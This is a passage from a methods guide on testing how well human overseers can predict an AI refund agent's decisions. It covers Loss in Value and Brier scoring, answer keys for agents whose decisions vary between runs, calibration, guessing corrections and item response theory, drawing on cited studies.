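When a system has many possible actions, right-or-wrong scoring can give almost everyone a similarly low score. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people watch an AI play a larger version of tic-tac-toe and predict four of its moves on a board of 36 squares. Ten people got the first move right, three the second, three the third and 80 the fourth. Three of the four items therefore show little about how people differ.

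Right-or-wrong scoring discarded information in the wrong answers. On the second move, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which the AI rated among its four best, but they scored zero, the same as someone who picked a hopeless square.

Koujalgi and colleagues proposed a measure called Loss in Value, which uses the AI's own estimate of how good each action is:

loss in value = value of the action the AI chose − value of the action the rater predicted

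A correct prediction has a loss of zero. In this game, an action's value was the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Predicting the second-best square gave a loss of 0.011 on the first move and 0.043 on the second, because the AI's top two squares were closer in value on the first move. A simpler version, Loss in Rank, counts how many places the predicted action ranks below the chosen one, so it gives a loss of 1 in both cases.

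The new measures revealed little in this experiment. Right-or-wrong scoring found no significant differences between eight groups who saw different explanations, and Loss in Rank found one. On the first move, people who saw one particular pair of explanations predicted squares that ranked on average 15 places too low, compared with 5 to 11 places in the other groups. The p-value was 0.042, which is weak evidence because the experiment had four moves and more than one measure. A reanalysis of an earlier experiment, with 124 people and four possible actions, found no significant differences.

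Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had more success with the measure in *Loss in Value*. They gave each of 69 people one of two versions of an AI's explanations and asked for 17 predictions in a similar game. Loss in Value scoring showed visible differences between the versions on six predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one.

Those six predictions led the researchers to a flaw in the newer version, which listed the AI's top five options for its previous move. On three of the predictions, the game was still going the same way, so picking from the list worked well. On the other three, the last move had changed the game, and people with the list chose outdated moves significantly more often than people without it. Women also predicted the AI significantly better than men with both versions when scored by Loss in Value, a difference that did not show up under right-or-wrong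 scoring. But the researchers seem to have picked the six predictions by looking at charts, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

When the AI plays well, scoring people by Loss in Value gives partial credit for the task-solving shortcut, a drawback neither paper discusses. The AI's second-best move is then usually a good one, so a strong player who has never watched the AI will have small losses. The tester can measure this credit by calculating the loss of a good player, or of another game-playing program, on the same items.

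A few items can also dominate the total loss. In one decision from the four-action game, the AI valued its options at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. Predicting the second-best option gave a loss of 59 points and predicting the third gave a loss of 315, so one of the larger errors added more to the total than five of the smaller ones. Loss in Rank avoids this, as does dividing each loss by the largest loss possible on that item.

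Loss in Value requires a system that assigns values to its actions, or at least probabilities to its possible outputs. The refund agent probably returns only a decision, which leaves no values to subtract, and a written explanation of why it preferred store credit wouldn't supply them. The tester could invent penalties for each kind of miss, but the score would then depend on the tester's opinion of which actions are similar. A better substitute is how often the agent chooses each action when it handles the same request many times. If it pays a refund in 50% of runs and offers store credit in 40%, predicting store credit is a near miss.

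### Answer keys for an agent that varies

Even recent language models often give different answers to the same input. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three recent models analyzed the same financial data several times and reached a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs of the same model disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

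Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't fully solve this. *MemCode* (2026) ran a test of 1,540 questions six times at a temperature of zero, and the number of correct answers still varied by up to 13. More answers than that may have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small variations in computation have a negligible effect on word probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline decisions are therefore the most likely to change. In any case, the tester should run the agent at the temperature the shop uses, because the overseer will see how the agent behaves at that setting.

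*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) describes a procedure that also works for making answer keys. The tester fixes the prompt and all the settings, runs the model many times in separate sessions, sorts the responses into categories and records the proportion in each. Garcia-Lorite and Merino used 50 or 100 runs per prompt.

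The number of runs needed depends on how precise the answer key has to be. If the agent approves a request 70% of the time, the standard error of the measured proportion is about 14 points with 10 runs, 6 with 50 and 5 with 100. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirmed this pattern by having a model rate one image 5,000 times, and chose 50 runs because more added little. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used only 10 runs per question and found that 50 barely changed their conclusions. But they were comparing models across many questions, while an answer key has to be accurate for each item. Rare behavior needs even more runs. If the agent does something 2% of the time, the tester has a 36% chance of never seeing it in 50 runs.

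Sorting the responses also takes care, because a response can correct itself partway through. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model to classify a borrower who was clearly a medium risk under the rules in the prompt. Some responses began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. These counted as wrong if scored by their first classification, but every response to that version of the prompt was correct when read to the end. For the refund agent, the key should record what happened to the customer's money rather than the first line of the reply.

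The tester also has to give the AI system exactly the input that raters see. Ge and colleagues found that models without special training in reasoning often changed their choice between two gambles when the order of the gambles was reversed.

Suppose the agent approves a request with a faded receipt in 70% of runs. If the tester scores each prediction against a fresh run, no firm guess can be right more than 70% of the time, however well the rater understands the agent. Ge and colleagues average this limit over all questions and call the average decisiveness. On a test with 10 questions like this one and 30 on which the agent always does the same thing, the best possible score on firm guesses is 92.5%.

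The tester could instead count the agent's majority decision as correct. This makes a perfect score possible, but it ignores the difference between an item where the agent makes that decision 55% of the time and one where it does so every time.

Dropping unstable items makes the answer key more consistent, but it may remove the cases an overseer most needs to know about. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions. Answers were 82–87% correct when an agent took at most two different sequences of actions on a question, but 41–65% correct when it took four or more. A tester who keeps only stable items will therefore probably exclude many of the agent's errors.

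Unstable items are worth keeping if raters give probabilities, because a rater who knows that the agent's behavior varies can give an intermediate probability. If raters answer yes or no, the tester should probably drop the least stable items and report how many there were and how often the agent broke the policy on them.

### Scoring probabilities

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Lower is better. If a rater says 0.7 and the agent approves, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If it refuses, the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. The agent approves the faded receipt 70% of the time, so this rater's expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A rater who says 1.0 has no penalty when the agent approves and a penalty of 1 when it refuses, which averages 0.30.

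A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that the Brier score is proper, and that someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The unsquared difference between prediction and outcome is not proper, though it looks sensible. The table compares the two rules for a request that the agent approves in 70% of runs.

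| Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the score is the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a rater who believes 70% does best by saying 100%. The logarithmic score, another common rule, is proper, meaning that raters do best by stating what they believe, but it gives an infinite penalty to a rater who says 100% and is wrong. One careless answer could make the average score for a whole test infinite, so the Brier score is safer.

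The expected Brier penalty has two parts. If p is the true approval rate and f is the forecast:

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from the agent's randomness, and no rater can reduce it. It is 0.21 for the faded receipt. The second part is the rater's error, which is 0 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.09 for a forecast of 1.0. A tester who has stored the proportions from many runs can score the second part directly, much as Mills and colleagues did with yes-or-no questions. A perfect rater then scores about zero on every item, even when the agent's behavior varies between runs.

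### Calibration and accuracy

A rater is calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A rater can be calibrated without predicting well. The refund agent approves 64% of random requests, so a rater who says "64%" every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about individual requests. Their Brier score is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23.

A rater who says either 90% or 10%, and who leans the right way 80% of the time in both cases, is overconfident but scores 0.17, which is much better. Saying 80% and 20% instead would improve the score only to 0.16, so overconfidence affects the score far less here than being able to tell requests apart.

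The Brier score combines these qualities. In 1973, Murphy separated them by dividing the score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Uncertainty depends on how often the event happens overall. "Reliability" here means calibration, not the consistency of test scores. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

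A low Brier score alone doesn't show that a forecaster learned anything from the individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that always gives the average rate for that group of questions. On random refund requests, this reference forecast scores 0.23, so the overconfident rater's 0.17 is about a quarter lower.

Confidence ratings from 1 to 5 are less useful than probabilities, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy, but we can't tell from the ratings how overconfident they became.

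Calibration is hard to measure for one person. If a rater makes 20 predictions at 80% confidence, the share that comes true has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the tester can't distinguish good calibration from moderate overconfidence.

### Guessing and effort

Some tests subtract points to correct for lucky guesses. With k options per item, the standard formula is:

corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (k − 1)

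A rater who gets 30 of 40 yes-or-no items right and 10 wrong has a corrected score of 20. The formula assumes this rater knew 20 answers and guessed at random on the other 20, getting half right.

That assumption fits prediction tests badly. A rater who knows only the refund policy never guesses. They can expect 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones on 40 random requests, for a corrected score of 32, despite knowing nothing about the agent. The formula also doesn't account for partial knowledge, such as ruling out two of four options.

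If every rater answers every item, the correction doesn't change their ranking, so there is little reason to use it. It matters when raters can skip items. In the earlier example, Ana, who skipped half the items, would receive 8 points, and Ben, who answered them all, would receive 10. This may be unfair to Ana if she would have done better than chance on the items she skipped, which is another reason to require an answer to every item. Item response theory can also estimate how often weak raters get an item right by guessing.

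Low scores may reflect low effort. Koujalgi et al. paid everyone $20 regardless of performance, and acknowledge that participants may not have tried very hard as a result. He et al. instead paid a bonus for predictions close to the AI's average choice.

A tester can base the bonus on the Brier score, but honest probabilities will earn only slightly more on average than other answers. If each item pays $1 minus the penalty in dollars, a rater who says 0.7 for the faded receipt earns an average of 9 cents more than one who says 1.0, and 1 cent more than one who says 0.6. Raters may not notice such small differences, so the tester should also explain that honest probabilities give the best average score.

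A prize for the top scorer can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. To win, a rater has to beat everyone else rather than do well on average, and extreme forecasts make an unusually good score more likely. A pass mark has a similar effect on candidates who expect to fall just short of it.

### How predictable the agent is

Statistical predictors fitted to a model's past decisions give some idea of how well anyone could predict it.

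In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They tested four families of models in two settings each. For each combination of model, setting and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute, then used the regression to predict 1,200 choices on new problems.

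The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices. Counting which option was better on more attributes predicted 63%, and weighting all the attributes equally predicted 69%. Two more flexible versions of the regression reached only 80.5% and 80.6%, which suggests that little was left to learn from the attributes.

Much of the remaining error came from the models' inconsistency. Freedman and Toni collected 12 answers to each problem by presenting the same information in four ways and running each version three times. Two answers to the same problem agreed 73.3% of the time. If a model gives its more common answer with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73.3% when p is about 0.84. Someone who ignored the order of presentation could therefore be right at most about 84% of the time, and the regression was already close to that limit. The limit would be lower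 if some problems were more variable than others.

The same regression matched the most common of the 12 answers 87% of the time, so the choice of answer key can change the same predictor's score by several points.

The limit varies between models and tasks. The regression predicted almost 90% of GPT-5-mini's choices between policies but only about 65% of those made by the reasoning version of Ministral 3, a smaller model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave each outcome a number for how strongly a model preferred it, then used these numbers to predict the model's choices between new pairs of outcomes. Across seven models, 94.4% of the predictions were correct. A rater who scores 80% could be close to the limit for one model and well below it for another.

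Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern in less artificial decisions: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whom to suspect in a game of Werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. They asked each model 16 questions about each case. From some of the answers they inferred one number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, this number explained about 60–90% of the variation in the other answers. More flexible versions of this predictor again did no better. However, the predictor used the model's other answers about the same case, which raters usually don't see.

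A tester can use a fitted predictor to set a lower limit on the best possible accuracy, and repeated runs to set an upper limit. For the refund agent, a tester could fit a regression that predicts the agent's decisions from the amount, date and receipt in past requests. If the regression predicts 94% of new decisions correctly and repeated runs put the maximum at 97%, a rater who scores 93% has little room to improve.

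The maximum also depends on what the observer can see. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then give a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers came from which line of reasoning it produced. Someone who reads the reasoning first can often make a better prediction than someone who sees only the input and can't know which line the model will take. If the shop's overseer can read the agent's reasoning before the refund goes out, raters should see it in the test too, and the answer key should come from runs that continue from that same reasoning.

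## Estimating item difficulty and rater ability

A rater's percent correct depends on both the rater's ability and the difficulty of the items. Suppose Carla correctly predicts 32 of 40 decisions by the refund agent, and Dan correctly predicts 28 of 40 on a different set of items. Carla's higher score (80% versus 70%) could mean that she predicts the agent better or that her items were easier. Similarly, the share of raters who get an item right depends on the raters as well as the item, so it rises when the tester recruits better raters.

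Item response theory (IRT) separates rater ability from item difficulty by estimating both from the full table of right and wrong answers. When raters answer different sets of items, this only works if the sets have some items or raters in common. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a rater with a higher score is better at predicting the agent or just had easier items.

### Models with one, two and three parameters

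The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that the rater answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the rater's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is the constant 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, whose units are called logits (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*). P depends only on the difference between them. A rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a rater with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. The zero point is arbitrary, and testers usually set it at the average ability or the average difficulty.

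If a rater's items are all equally difficult, the best estimate of ability is that difficulty plus the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose Carla's items all have difficulty −1 and Dan's all have difficulty 0.5. Carla's estimated ability is then −1 + ln(32/8) = 0.39, and Dan's is 0.5 + ln(28/12) = 1.35. Dan is the better predictor, even though he got a lower percentage of his items right.

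If Carla and Dan had answered the same items, the Rasch model would have ranked them the same way percent correct does, because its ability estimate for a given set of items depends only on how many the rater gets right. A tester who gives everyone the same 40 items therefore doesn't need the model to rank the raters. The model is useful when raters answer different items, or when the tester wants to find faulty items or know how precise each rater's score is.

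The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

On an item of difficulty 0, increasing a rater's ability from −1 to 1 raises the chance of success from 27% to 73% if the item's discrimination, a, is 1, from 12% to 88% if a is 2, and from 45% to 55% if a is 0.2. An item with very low discrimination adds almost only noise to the score.

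The three-parameter model also allows for guessing. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, write it as:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here c is the probability that someone with very low ability answers correctly. Setting c to 0 gives the two-parameter model, and also setting a to 1 gives the Rasch model. On a yes-or-no item where guessing succeeds half the time, c is 0.5. A rater with ability 1 has an 87% chance of correctly answering such an item if its difficulty is 0, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.87. A rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 75% chance, compared with 50% when c is 0.

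At first, the tester knows neither the raters' abilities nor the item parameters. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a standard way to estimate both. The software starts with rough abilities, such as each rater's number of right answers, and finds the item parameters that best fit them. It then uses those parameters to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the results fit well enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. Another approach is to estimate abilities and item parameters together with a Bayesian hierarchical model, as *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) does with a two-parameter model of students' answers. Such a model typically pulls the estimates for items with few answers toward the average of all items, which helps when the pilot is small.

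### How much an item reveals about a rater

Statisticians measure how much an answer reveals about ability with a quantity called information. In the Rasch model, an item's information for a given rater is P(1 − P), which is largest when the rater has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The three-parameter formula is:

information = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of a rater's ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. When the rater's ability equals the item's difficulty and the discrimination a is 1, an item without guessing provides 0.25 units of information. With a 50% guessing floor, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 0.75, and the item provides only (0.25/0.75) × 0.5² = 0.083 units. Forty items therefore provide 10 units without guessing and 3.3 with it, for standard errors of about 0.32 and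 0.55. A yes-or-no test would need 120 items to be as precise as a 40-item test on which nobody can guess.

The table shows what happens when the items are too easy or too hard for the rater.

| Difficulty of the items | Information per item, no guessing | Information per item, 50% floor | Standard error with 40 items, no guessing | Standard error with 40 items, 50% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits below the rater's ability | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
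| Equal to the rater's ability | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 2 logits above the rater's ability | 0.105 | 0.011 | 0.49 | 1.50 |

If raters can't get items right by guessing, an item that is too hard for a rater is as informative as one that is too easy by the same amount. On yes-or-no items, guessing gives raters a 50% chance of being right, so hard items provide almost no information about weaker raters, whose correct answers are mostly lucky guesses. A yes-or-no test made up of difficult items can therefore measure experts reasonably well but be close to useless for beginners. A single reliability coefficient for total scores doesn't show this difference.

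Offering more options makes items more informative. With four equally plausible options, the guessing floor is 25%, and an item whose difficulty matches the rater's ability provides 0.15 units of information, almost twice as much as a yes-or-no item. The gain disappears if raters can immediately rule out two of the options. Increasing discrimination helps even more, because information grows with the square of discrimination. When difficulty matches the rater's ability, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1.

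These models treat answers as right or wrong. If raters give probabilities instead, the tester can group them into a few ordered categories, such as very wrong, slightly wrong, slightly right and very right, and use a version of the Rasch model that gives partial credit.

### When weak raters don't guess

A guessing floor of 50% describes a rater who guesses at random. A rater who takes the task-solving shortcut gets nearly every deviation wrong, so their success rate on deviations is well below that floor.

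The shortcut causes a further problem if the test mixes deviations with policy-following items. In the earlier example, rater B predicted deviations better than rater A but did worse on policy-following cases, and someone who knew only the policy got all of those cases right. If the ability scale mainly reflects knowledge of the deviations, the policy-following items will have negative discrimination, meaning that raters with higher ability are less likely to get them right. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo regard negative discrimination as a sign of an unusual problem, one that a well-selected set shouldn't contain.

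In this case, removing the items would be a mistake, because a test with only deviations would give a perfect score to someone who always predicts that the agent will break the policy. The tester should instead estimate two abilities for each rater, one from the deviations and one from the policy-following items. This is the IRT version of reporting the two subscores separately. The drawback is that each estimate uses only half the items. An estimate from 20 well-matched items has a standard error of about 0.45 if nobody guesses and 0.77 if the floor is 50%.

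### Pilot samples and item fit

A pilot gives the draft items to people similar to those who will take the test. According to Liu and colleagues, the international school survey PISA requires 250 to 750 respondents per item in each country. In their own study of 20 algebra questions, they treated at least 99 respondents per item as enough for a basic Rasch analysis. When they repeated the analysis with 50 of their respondents, the difficulty estimates correlated at 0.92 with those from the full sample and typically differed from them by about 0.55 logits. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the full sample included the same 50 people. The estimates for the easiest and hardest items were the least trustworthy.

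Yes-or-no items need larger pilots, just as they need longer tests, because raters can guess the right answer half the time. If 100 pilot raters all have abilities that match the item's difficulty, and the tester knows those abilities, the standard error of the difficulty estimate is 0.2 without guessing and 0.35 with a 50% guessing floor. Reaching 0.2 with the floor would take 300 raters. Standard errors are larger in real pilots because the tester has to estimate the abilities too. Estimating discrimination or the guessing floor takes still more data, so a tester with only 100 raters should probably fix both and estimate only difficulty.

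A shop with six overseers can't learn much about its test items from those six people. It could pilot the items on clerks from other branches who have worked with the same agent. The pilot group should include both beginners and experienced clerks, because if everyone has similar ability, even a good item will appear not to distinguish between people.

After fitting a model, the tester checks whether the responses to each item match the model's predictions. Suppose 150 pilot raters fall into three groups of 50, with abilities close to −1, 0 and 1. The table compares invented results for three items with the Rasch prediction for an item of difficulty 0, assuming no guessing.

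| Ability group | Rasch prediction | Sound item | Flat item | Reversed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% correct | 30% | 48% | 66% |
| 0 | 50% correct | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% correct | 76% | 52% | 34% |

With 50 people in a group, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the sound item's small differences from the prediction are within sampling error. Raters may be guessing on the flat item because the agent's decision depends on something they can't see. The reversed item may have the wrong answer in the key, or it may be a policy-following case in which experienced raters expect the agent to deviate from the policy.

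In a smaller pilot, the tester can correlate success on each item with the score on all the others. An item with a correlation near zero or negative deserves the same investigation. In either case, the tester should look for the cause before dropping the item. Deleting every item that fits poorly makes the remaining data look cleaner, but it may also remove items about behavior that overseers need to know about.

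### A test with almost no discrimination

An experiment on AI-generated music gives an example of a failed fit. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to identify the AI song in pairs of one song made by AI and one made by humans. Listeners could also answer that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell, but these answers were always wrong. Recognizing an AI system's work is a different task from predicting its behavior, but the statistical problem is the same.

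The analysis covered 308 listeners who each judged four pairs of songs, two matched at random and two chosen for their similarity. They answered correctly 34% of the time. A two-parameter model gave the items an average discrimination of 0.016 for random pairs and 0.024 for similar pairs. The researchers cite a guideline that classes anything below 0.35 as very low. At a discrimination of 0.02, a listener with ability 2 is only about 2 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than one with ability −2. The model scored about 0.003 on a measure of improvement over a constant success rate, where 0 means no improvement.

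The difference between the two kinds of pairs was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but both values were practically zero, so this doesn't make the test adequate. The researchers switched to another kind of statistical model for their main analysis.

Figueiredo and colleagues attribute the low discrimination to the difficulty of the task, but a hard item can discriminate well if experts get it right and everyone else gets it wrong. A more likely cause is that each person gave only four answers, which is far too few to estimate ability. In the main analysis, listeners did better if they had more than ten years of practical musical experience or already knew about AI music services, so there were probably real differences between people that the IRT model couldn't detect with so little data. Someone building a prediction test should therefore have each rater answer many items in a pilot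 before concluding that people don't differ.

### Items that share an original input

Most IRT models assume local independence, which means that among raters of equal ability, success on one item does not make success on another more or less likely.

Counterfactual items often violate this assumption. A tester may make four items from the same $40 coat request by changing the amount, the date, the receipt and the coat's color. Misreading the original request can cause a rater to get all four wrong, and having handled a similar coat return can help a rater get all four right. The four answers then contain less information than four answers about unrelated requests. If the model doesn't account for this, its standard errors will be too small.

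A rough correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items made from each original and r is the average correlation between their answers after accounting for ability. For 40 items made from ten originals, with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.6, so the test is only as precise as one with 25 independent items. The standard error with a 50% floor rises from 0.55 to about 0.69.

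The simplest remedy is to show each rater only one item per original. If originals are scarce, the tester can treat each group of related items as one larger item scored from 0 to 4, or add a term to the model that allows each rater to do better or worse than usual on each original. Showing raters the agent's answers during the test creates a similar problem, because what they learn from one item can help with the next. Their ability then changes during the test, but the standard models assume it stays fixed.

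### What makes a prediction item hard

An item is hard when the target model does something people don't expect, as when the classifier made errors in the image experiment by Yang and colleagues. To predict which items will be hard, a tester needs to know what people expect after seeing some of the model's behavior.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgments about a language model's ability to answer questions. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its response to the other and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, on subjects ranging from mathematics to law.

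For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimates. So the researchers trained BERT, the early language model used in the hotel review experiment, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, and collected more judgments on those. BERT's predictions, which matched a pattern in the data, suggest that people are more likely to revise their beliefs after seeing a model make a mistake than after seeing it succeed. The predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one.

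People's revisions were fairly consistent. BERT could predict from the text of two questions whether most people would change their estimate, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler predictor that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. The test set exaggerates how predictable people are, because ordinary pairs would be harder to classify. Two-thirds of its 492 pairs came from the 1% that BERT had rated most likely to change people's beliefs, and the rest came from the 1% it had rated least likely.

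People's expectations were sometimes wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the language models the researchers tested, correctly tracked which positions three friends were playing after a series of swaps in a soccer match. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question, but it got that one wrong. Newer models make different mistakes, but this method can still find difficult items. A tester can show people one of the refund agent's decisions, record what they expect the agent to do with a related request, and look for cases where most people are wrong.

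Vafa and colleagues studied people as a group and acknowledge that individuals may generalize differently. Their data therefore help explain why an item is hard, but not which people will get it right. The people they studied also judged whether a model would succeed, while most prediction items require predicting what it will do.

People have other expectations that don't come from watching the model. A study by He and colleagues found that people's own choices influence their predictions of GPT-4o's choices. In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices. Participants projected their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto the AI, but they predicted other people much more accurately. In the original experiment, a participant's predictions on one problem were also related to that participant's choices on similar problems. In IRT, a preference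 that influences predictions on several items can therefore look like ability if it happens to match the target model's.

An item can also be surprising without being useful. The table shows invented results for clerks who have never used the refund agent and clerks who have worked with it for a month.

| Request and decision | New clerks correct | Experienced clerks correct |
|---|---|---|
| $40 coat with receipt, approved | 95% | 95% |
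| $400 coat with receipt, refused | 15% | 75% |
| $45 coat with receipt, refused for no apparent reason | 10% | 10% |

The $45 refusal is the hardest item, but experience doesn't help anyone predict it, so it doesn't help measure raters. It may still be worth reporting as an example of unpredictable behavior. A test of predictive understanding needs items like the $400 one, which surprises new clerks but is predictable to those who know the agent.

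### How people estimate an AI's ability

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) is the largest IRT study of people's beliefs about an AI in the literature covered here. It measured something close to, but not the same as, predictive understanding. In the study, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated how many of the 12 they had answered correctly, and how many another person or an AI had. They could earn a bonus for accurate estimates of the other's score.

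About a third of the participants got no feedback. The rest learned their own score and the other's score after each set. The other people's answers came from the five best and five worst performers in a 34-person pilot. For each topic, the researchers chose language models that did about as well as those people, so that any difference in the estimates would come from beliefs about AI rather than actual performance.

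Without feedback, participants estimated that the AI had scored 3.0 points higher than they had, and that other people had scored 0.8 points higher. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates mainly over the first four to six sets. By the end, they still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points higher, and the weaker AI about 0.2 points higher, than people who had done equally well. The experiment took place in January 2023, so the size of the initial overestimate may not apply to people who have since used much better models every day.

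Kelly and colleagues modeled each estimate as depending on a perceived ability minus a perceived difficulty:

estimated score = f(aᵒ − dᵒ)

Here aᵒ is the ability the participant attributes to the AI or other person, dᵒ is how difficult the participant thinks the set was for that player, and f converts the difference into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. The simpler version gave each participant one perceived ability for the other player, while the multidimensional version gave four, one for each trivia topic.

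The researchers fitted both versions to the first 12 sets and tested them on the last four. The multidimensional version predicted participants' estimates better. For estimates of the AI, its average log-likelihood was −1.72, compared with −1.82 for the simpler version (closer to zero is better). These values correspond to typical probabilities of about 18% and 16% for the participant's actual estimate, compared with 8% if all 13 possible scores were equally likely. For estimates of other people, the log-likelihoods were −1.74 and −1.81. Participants had therefore noticed that the other player was better at some topics than at others, although the improvement in fit was modest.

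Participants still expected the AI to be more uniform than it was. Their estimates for the four topics were more strongly correlated for the AI than for other people, even though the researchers had matched the actual scores by topic. After the first round with the weaker AI, participants lowered their estimates on all four topics, including math and video games, where their estimates were already too low. By the fourth round, their estimates varied more between topics, but still less than the AI's actual scores did.

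People also seemed to use themselves as a reference less when judging the AI than when judging other people. For estimates of other people, the best model started from the participant's own perceived ability and added a difference for each topic. For estimates of the AI, a model that didn't use the participant's own ability fitted slightly better. Participants may have relied less on themselves here because trivia has right answers, unlike He and colleagues' economic problems.

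The ability in this model is the AI's ability as the participant sees it. Someone who wrongly believes that the AI gets everything right has a high aᵒ but poor predictive understanding. To measure participants' predictive understanding, a researcher would have to compare each estimate with the AI's actual score. For example, an estimate within one point of that score could count as correct, which would give each person 16 items. Kelly and colleagues have released their data, so this would not require a new experiment. However, only about a third of the participants received no feedback, and only some of those estimated an AI's scores. Among participants who did receive feedback, predictive understanding probably changed as they learned.

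The results give a tester reason to check whether one ability is enough. An overseer may know how the refund agent handles clothing but not electronics, and a combined score would hide this. The tester can fit models with one and two abilities and compare how well they predict answers left out of the fitting, as Kelly and colleagues did. If the two-ability model predicts clearly better, the tester should score each product category separately and include enough items to estimate each score.

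### Estimating difficulty from item features

In a basic IRT model, each item has its own difficulty, unrelated to the others. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which compares how well people and AI systems answer questions, points out that this makes it hard to generalize to new questions. A tester who had piloted 40 refund requests would know how difficult each one was but have no estimate for a 41st.

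Another option is to estimate what each feature of an item adds to its difficulty. For counterfactual items about the refund agent, the formula could be:

b = w₀ + w₁ × (agent's new decision breaks the policy) + w₂ × (new decision differs from the original one)

Each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w₀ is the difficulty of an item with neither feature, and w₁ and w₂ are the amounts the two features add to it. This is called the linear logistic test model. Suppose the pilot gives weights of −1.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The table shows the results for the four changes to the earlier $40 request, for a rater of ability 0 who doesn't guess.

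| Change | Breaks the policy | Decision changes | Estimated difficulty | Chance of a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat's color changed | No | No | −1.5 | 82% |
| Receipt removed | No | Yes | −1.0 | 73% |
| Purchase moved back to 32 days ago | Yes | No | 0.5 | 38% |
| Amount raised to $400 | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 27% |

The tester then has to estimate only three numbers from the pilot instead of one for each item, so the pilot needs fewer raters. The tester also gets a rough difficulty for items nobody has answered yet. The estimates will be wrong for individual items, because two features can't capture everything that makes a request hard to predict. A better version adds a random term for each item, which lets the tester also estimate how much difficulty the features fail to explain. The study of seven kinds of changed questions gives some reason to expect this approach to work,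 because people's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change.

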